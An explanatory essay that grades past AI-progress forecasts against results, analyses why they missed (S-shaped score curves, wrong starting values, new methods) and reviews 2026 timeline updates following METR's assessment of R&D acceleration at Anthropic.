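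Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Some of Cotra's readers doubted that the agents could explain these results well enough to write the journal paper, but Cotra considers her forecast about the paper beaten in spirit because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

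She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of finished tasks supports this only weakly. Her probabilities imply 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 finished tasks by the end of the year, so one would expect three with about 60% of the time gone. She counted two as clearly done, or four with the visual novel and the journal paper. Ten tasks are too few to measure a difference of 30% to 50%, so her figure depends mostly on her judgement of how easily the models did the tasks.

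The results also differ by field. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while video and organising were roughly on schedule.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, a reader would have forecast well by assuming that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

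He first reviewed his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article on whether human-level AI might arrive by 2030, with rough figures for the end of 2026. He judges about three of these to be on track and three or four too slow. That August he made formal forecasts for the expert panel, though he calls them rushed. Three results fell within his ranges, and his other two forecasts were much too low. He then added forecasts from other panel members, a survey of researchers and *AI 2027*.

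| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | over 3 hours by spring |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
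| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

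Some forecasts in the comparison did not underestimate the pace of change. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest public predictions, and this selection gives the opposite picture. By 4 September it had settled five of its 11 entries, and only one of those, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, had come true. The other four had predicted progress too soon. They included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

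The fourth was a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in March 2025 expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was not true even at Anthropic. *2025 in AI predictions* also judged the prediction false in the relevant sense and noted that lines of code are a poor measure. Neither verdict contradicts Todd's rule, which would give Amodei until September 2026, but Musk's prediction is harder to describe as only a little too optimistic.

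The forecasts in both lists were chosen in ways that favour the lists' results. The ledger collects striking claims, and people who want attention have more reason to promise too much than too little. Todd relies heavily on difficult tests of mathematics and programming, where progress was exceptionally fast. The AI Digest survey does not fit his statement that almost everyone underestimated progress, since its median forecast was close on most benchmarks and too high on one.

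Checking forecasts before their deadlines can also make them look too low. Progress can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 by October, but a forecast that was too high cannot be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd's table therefore contains several forecasts that progress has overtaken, while any that were too high still count as open. The same applies to Cotra's scores in August and to the panel's time horizon forecast. The ledger can make forecasts look too high, because many of its bold claims had short deadlines that have passed.

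For mathematics, this effect is far too small to change Todd's conclusion. Progress was about 28 years ahead of the researchers' median date, and FrontierMath scores were already higher in 2025 than Todd had expected for the end of 2026. His ranking of the groups has less support. The superforecasters were slightly closer than the experts on time horizons, and the claim that company leaders did best depends on which leaders and which of their statements one includes.

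## Why forecasts missed

Some forecasters gave written reasons for their numbers, so the usual explanations for their errors can be checked. No single explanation fits every error. Hardly any of the errors arose because developers train their models toward well-known tests, although this is a popular explanation.

### The S-shaped path of scores

Scores on a scale from 0 to 100% tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a model's ability improves at a steady rate, the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow by the same factor each year. When the odds double, a score of 5% becomes nearly 10%, a score of 50% becomes 67%, and a score of 90% becomes 95%. Anyone who draws a straight line through the first few scores will therefore underestimate the scores that follow.

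The forecasters in the 2021 contest did not make this mistake. They predicted a realistic curve but missed one very large jump. From a starting score of 6.9% on MATH, they predicted scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, so they expected the odds of a correct answer to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 each year. The odds actually grew 14-fold in the first year and 2.3-fold in the second.

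On SWE-bench Verified, the same idea led people to predict scores that were too high. Epoch AI reports that some participants in the survey for 2025 placed the benchmark's score of 72% on the steep part of the curve and expected it to saturate soon at around 90%. But the curve is steepest at 50%, and it may level off below 100%. The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the tasks, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve slightly more than all of them combined. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts exceeded the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

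### Wrong starting values

Most forecasters start from the current value, so an error in that value carries over into the forecast. The survey's organisers told participants that the best Cybench score was 35%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

The survey's starting value for SWE-bench Verified was too high. It was o3's score of 71.7%, which AI Digest later excluded because, by its account, o3 had five attempts at each task. The best score with one attempt was 62%.

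The table shows what the median forecasts would have been if they had started from the corrected values and the odds had risen by the same factor. On Cybench, for example, going from 35% to 62% triples the odds, and tripling them from the corrected starting value of 45% gives 71%.

| Question | Value in the survey | Corrected value | Median forecast | Same growth from corrected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
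| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |

The correction removes nearly half of the error on Cybench and most of the error on SWE-bench Verified. These reductions are approximate because people who answered before the o3 announcement started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, as did some who answered later.

Bad starting values also affected forecasts in the 2022 tournament, as Hadshar shows in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* by quoting the teams' written reasons. Many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article to predict the price of computing power. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Some participants predicted future prices higher than those already available.

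Forecasts in the survey for 2025 missed partly because of the outdated revenue figure and partly because many participants expected revenue to grow just two- to threefold a year. A September 2024 projection by OpenAI gave this expectation some support. It put the company's 2025 revenue at $11.6 billion, about three times its annualised revenue that August. Confusion between annualised and full-year revenue probably mattered little, since only two of the 33 written reasons clearly contained that mistake.

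### Difficulty for people and for models

Forecasters often base predictions on how hard a benchmark looks instead of extrapolating from past scores. This is unreliable because problems that are hard for people may be easy for models. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that some supposedly very difficult FrontierMath problems needed few ideas, and that the models' results surprised even the benchmark's creators.

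The same method can also produce forecasts that are too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores well above 50% by the end of 2025, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, cautious forecasters expected models to struggle with images, but models can do much of the test without the graphical interface.

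The Cybench forecasts are a fairly good example of people ignoring a trend. Some participants wrote that the tasks were hard but did not explain how they got from that to their forecast. The expert panel's 2026 forecast for time horizons is a clearer example, since it implied much slower growth than METR had already measured.

For MATH, however, extending the slow early trend would not have improved the forecast. The benchmark's creators were right that models needed better methods, but those methods arrived within a year and a half.

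### New methods

Google built Minerva, the model that set the 2022 record on MATH, by training an existing language model on another 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google also had the model write out its reasoning and took the most common of many answers. Researchers did not show how well these last two techniques worked until early 2022, months after the contest's forecasts. New methods are therefore the best explanation for the largest miss on record.

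The o3 announcement provides another test because it came while the survey for 2025 was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low, and o3 had already beaten that forecast by the end of 2024. Learning about this one reasoning model raised the median to about 10 points too high.

This test cannot separate the effect of the new method from that of the new starting value, because o3 also raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI measured at most 18.7% for o3 and later used its own measurements to decide the result. The gap between the two measurements probably explains part of the overestimate.

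New methods can also change the long-term rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have predicted about a 9-fold increase over two years, while the new rate gives about a 100-fold increase.

The same analysis attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

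### Training toward well-known benchmarks

The 2025 results are evidence against the idea that forecasters overlooked developers' strong incentive to raise the scores they advertise. If forecasters had overlooked it, scores should have exceeded forecasts most on the benchmarks that companies cared about most. But the score on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the median forecast, even though Anthropic often put that benchmark first in its announcements and some people's job was to raise models' scores on it. On Cybench, where many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, the score was 20 points above the median forecast.

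Forecasters had already included this incentive in their predictions. People who predicted at least 1.2 on RE-Bench often argued that developers would optimise for such tasks, but the best recorded score was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, though stronger models might have done better. GPT-4 exceeded the range that Hypermind's forecasters expected on MMLU without needing special training for the test. *AI forecasting two years in* attributes GPT-4's record mainly to a larger model and more training.

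Training toward benchmarks does little to explain why forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong, though it may help explain why those scores rise faster than practical usefulness.

### Whether selection creates the pattern

People write forecasting questions about things they expect to change, and they repeat the most striking misses. Forecast errors on new benchmarks also look more one-sided than they are, because a record score cannot fall. The first MATH forecast could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low.

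*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the Open Philanthropy analysis that found no overall bias in either direction, largely avoids these problems. Of the tournament's 111 questions, it covers all 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, and compares results with the full predicted distributions instead of counting points.

The overall figure combines two opposite errors. Prieto separated the questions by subject and found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though this could be due to chance. Many of the overestimates were large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

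Selection can therefore explain why it seems that people underestimate everything about AI, but not why they underestimated benchmark scores. The evidence that they overestimated other areas is weaker than it looks. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends on conference dates. Most of the questions also closed too early to reflect the changes that followed ChatGPT.

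By 2025, the bias on benchmarks was much smaller. About a third of the survey's participants gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with 58% for revenue. However, five benchmarks in one year are too few to prove that the bias has gone.

Three forecasts were too high, which also counts against a general rule that AI moves faster than expected. Robustness to altered photographs and the score on SWE-bench Verified both improved less than forecast, though a wrong starting value explains most of the SWE-bench error. The clearest case is public concern, where the median forecast of 2% would have put technology on a par with crime and education among Americans' main concerns. Some forecasters who predicted more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public, which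 did not happen on that scale.

### Spending and progress per unit of computation

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. According to Hadshar, that forecast was already too low in 2023. Teams wrote that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting expenses, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. The experts began with much higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion.

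Forecasters had good reason to distrust the best-known trend. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. One team calculated that, on this trend, the largest run in 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. But many forecasters overcorrected by applying only a modest multiplier to current costs. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release gave companies a new reason to spend.

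Higher spending does not explain the surprises of 2022. Chinchilla set the MMLU record with the same amount of training computation as its predecessor, Gopher. Minerva was based on Google's PaLM, and one tournament team estimated that PaLM's training cost was in the same range as that of AlphaZero, a 2017 game-playing program.

Spending explains more of the progress in 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* attributes about 7 points of that year's 18-point gain on MATH to a larger model and more training data, and another 4 to a better balance between model size and data.

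If developers spent more than forecasters expected, progress per dollar may have been no faster than expected. The best available check uses Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might match people, which made separate predictions for growth in computation and the efficiency of training methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in that report, and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI. The first expected figure below is calculated from the other two.

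| Growth per year | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Efficiency, meaning how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance, improved much faster than expected. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expectation and outcome. Progress per dollar was also faster than expected, since by 2023 computing power was already cheaper than either Cotra or the tournament's superforecasters had predicted for 2024 or 2025.

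Cotra's efficiency estimate was weak, as she said herself. It came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. She then assumed slower progress for general AI, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow task more directly. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra's more serious mistake was her estimate of how much computation human-level AI would need. That estimate affects her predicted date for such AI, but not this comparison of growth rates.

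The comparison also covers only training. Newer models use far more computation for each answer, and when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast. None of the forecasts described here predicted spending per answer, so actual progress per dollar of use can't be compared with a forecast.

Better evidence would require forecasts that state a budget, for example by predicting the score of a model that costs $100 million to train and 10 cents per answer. Developers would also have to publish their training and per-answer costs. To measure efficiency directly, researchers could train models with old and new methods on the same budget and test them on unpublished problems. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 did not tie their benchmark predictions to a budget, so even perfect cost data could not fully settle why those predictions missed.

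## What the record implies for forecasts

Forecasters can avoid several of these errors by choosing a method that suits the quantity they are predicting. It is harder to decide what a missed forecast implies for open questions, especially the question of when AI will match people at all kinds of work.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Context length, price and time horizon have no ceiling of 100%, and for long periods each has changed by a roughly constant factor per year. Such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending the line gives:

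future value = current value × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time in days)

For a falling price, the forecaster divides instead of multiplying and uses the halving time.

Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 started by extrapolating the past trend. The record in January was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a level the original trend implied for around September. However, the 95% interval for that result started at 5.3 hours, so it was also consistent with almost no growth.

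Small differences in growth rate soon lead to very different forecasts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 210 days gives 56 hours after two years, while 135 days gives 212 hours.

A fitted line also doesn't show what sustains the growth. Context windows stopped growing at around a million tokens because longer inputs were expensive and customers had substitutes. Before extending a line, a forecaster can work out what the predicted value would cost and who would pay for it. For price forecasts, the starting date matters most, because a line fitted to the rapid early falls soon gives prices that are far too low.

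### S-shaped curves for scores

A straight line through benchmark scores eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by extending the odds of a correct answer, which can grow without limit, and converting them back into a score:

odds = score ÷ (highest possible score − score)

The highest possible score may be below 100% if some questions have wrong reference answers or faulty tests. Suppose the best score rises from 20% to 40% in one year. The table extends this rise in three ways.

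| Years ahead | Straight line | S-curve with a limit of 100% | S-curve with a limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 61% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 93% | 81% |

After one more year, the two S-curves are still only 3 points apart, so early scores are little help in estimating the limit. A forecaster has to estimate it another way, such as from an audit of the questions or the share of tasks that at least one model has solved. SWE-bench Verified needed such a check, because many people forecast scores near 90% on a test with faulty tasks.

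A forecast that assumes the right limit can still be wrong if a new method suddenly multiplies the odds, as happened on MATH in 2022. The forecast range has to be wide enough to allow for such a jump.

### Checking for a change of slope

When a new model scores well above the trend, progress may have become faster, or it may have jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The two look the same at first. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a line rising 6 points a year from GPT-4 would have reached 137 in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 that month, about a year ahead of the line. By August 2025, GPT-5 was more than 9 points above it. The widening gap was the evidence that progress had become faster.

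Measurement error makes later changes in pace harder to detect. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. After GPT-5, the record rose at a rate of 11 to 19 points a year, depending on where in this range the true score lies. A forecaster with only these two models could not tell whether progress had slowed or sped up compared with the usual 14 points a year.

Extrapolating from a single outlier can produce absurd predictions. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably had a time horizon of more than 40 hours, and considers what would follow if horizons then doubled every month. After a year, the horizon would be about 164,000 hours, or some 80 working years. The post warns against putting much confidence in an extrapolation from so little data.

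The growth of a total can also accelerate when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold for part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. If OpenAI had started from $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and grown 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic had started from $0.9 billion and grown tenfold, their combined revenue would have grown 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. Anthropic's rising share therefore accounts for part of the apparent acceleration, though probably not all of it.

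### How far a surprise should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow. A benchmark score then comes in that had a 60% chance of occurring if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of fast progress is:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

How far a score moves the belief depends only on the ratio between the two chances. A score with chances of 6% and 2% would be much more surprising, but it would move the belief exactly as far.

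If the high score does not occur, the same rule lowers the probability of fast progress from 30% to about 18%. People who revise their beliefs after every striking result but ignore the uneventful months will become convinced of fast progress even if it is slow. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls recent revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" and cites evidence that he thinks counts against fast progress. For example, Google DeepMind caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in published models in 2026, which would be surprising if better internal models had given those two companies a decisive advantage.

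Four surprises of this size would raise the probability from 30% to 97% if they were independent, but benchmark scores are not independent, because one better model can raise all of them. Epoch AI found that scores on the benchmarks in the survey for 2025 were strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. Once the first high score is known, the other three may be likely whether progress is fast or slow. If each then has a 90% chance under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress, all four surprises together raise the probability only to 65%.

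In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI should end up about 98% confident in the experts' view if the four outcomes were independent, but only 74% confident if the outcomes amounted to a single surprise of average size.

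### From missed forecasts to human-level AI

Repeated underestimates are a good reason to bring forward the expected date of human-level AI, as many people argue, but only moderately. Forecasters base both that date and their benchmark forecasts partly on the same beliefs about the pace of progress. If benchmarks keep improving faster than those beliefs imply, the beliefs are probably too cautious and the date is probably too late. The change should be moderate because the surprises of 2022 largely shared one cause, and forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the results.

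The tournament's data seem to count against the argument. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. In the survey for 2025, the accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts also hardly depended on when they expected human-level machines.

These results make it hard to pick out the best long-range forecasters by their short-run scores, but they don't show that a group should keep its dates after most of its members have made the same mistake. The tournament's correlation also concerns risks by 2100, not dates for human-level AI, and the questions behind it covered energy and weapons as well as AI. A more direct test comes in 2030. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial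 general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and expects human-level AI to take decades, makes a stronger objection. He considers benchmarks a poor proxy for progress toward such AI, so faster progress on them changes little. Epoch AI partly supports this view. The research problems in RE-Bench are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so benchmark scores can rise much faster than models' usefulness.

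Revenue is the best available answer to Erdil, since customers pay for a model only if they find it useful. The survey's participants expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet their median revenue forecast for 2025 was about half the actual figure. But revenue can also grow because more people discover what models could already do, and rapid sales of coding tools are little evidence of progress on work that models still do badly. The revenue figures are therefore strong evidence that AI is becoming useful quickly, but much weaker evidence about when it will be able to do every job.

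Bottlenecks may also slow progress later. According to Tadepalli, people who expect human-level AI to take a long time usually argue that AI could automate AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied the question closely. Physical work may take longer still. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who are relaxed about the risks expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the real world slowly. Past underestimates of benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what happens after AI reaches a level that no benchmark has yet measured.

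### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model to forecast dates for AI milestones from current evidence. One of the main milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much computation and research progress it would take to build one, and how quickly developers are approaching that level.

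The model at first relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes two serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the growth of horizons will accelerate, and the assumed acceleration can change the predicted date enormously.

In August 2026 they therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus one):

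months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This calculation puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is poorly known. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which are probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Employees in an Anthropic survey reported an average of 4. If the true value in August was 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

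All three methods gave similar dates, which the project's researchers found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely. All of them assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
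| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence from inside Anthropic changed these forecasts. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 of the company's employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

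METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results for growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate:

- 1.9 times in the main analysis, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8
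- between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis
- 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal data rule out that reading, but outsiders can't examine the unreleased models behind them.

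Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement more credible, but readers have to take much of that judgement on trust.

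METR is less sure of the cause than of the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Training is not the only use of computing power, however. Researchers also need it to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a model in which:

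software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If research computation grows in proportion to labour, it accounts for 45% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Removing computation's part of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI's labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. His argument is plausible, but he infers what Anthropic did from its incentives rather than from figures.

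A company can run more copies of an AI researcher only if it has chips for them. If progress also depends on chips for experiments, growth in chip supply limits how much these AI researchers can speed it up.

### Forecasts after METR's report

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress in AI was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The new estimate is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the project had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario.

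All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. The table shows their predicted dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, using several of their methods.

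| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

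The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because, like the four related benchmarks, they are not independent. They rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or employees' reports about themselves. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. That would be little surprise, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

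Employees' reports of speed-ups from AI are especially doubtful. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the factor were even 7, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

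In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because that requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research produces still better models. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation. This counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks but does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computation will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace.

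The predicted dates depend on whether the acceleration continues. If progress stays at twice the old pace, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace keeps doubling every year, those two years will bring almost nine years' worth. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

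METR's report justifies earlier dates than the August forecasts, because an outside team with unusual access found faster progress than most forecasters expected. But a year of faster growth at one company is too short a record to treat 2027 as settled. Greenblatt's experience is another reason for caution. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, when the best model reached only two to four. For the following year he expected modest acceleration, and METR's central estimate was well above that.

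### Politics and other things without trend lines

Nardo expects forecasts about AI to get worse because AI's course will depend more and more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in time horizons, but they have no comparable trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate, whether job losses will cause a backlash, or whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

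Nardo's evidence is that forecasts have already become less precise. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario alone over a weekend and described a single course of events for the next five years. *AI 2027* took a team months to write and looked only two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges for its dates and different endings depending on whether companies slow down. The comparison is only partly fair, since a single story without probabilities is not necessarily a better forecast than a range that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty.

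The AI Futures Project leaves political responses out of its model, so its dates for 2027 apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. The project is calling for a pause, and trends in benchmarks or time horizons cannot be used to estimate how likely governments or companies are to agree to one.
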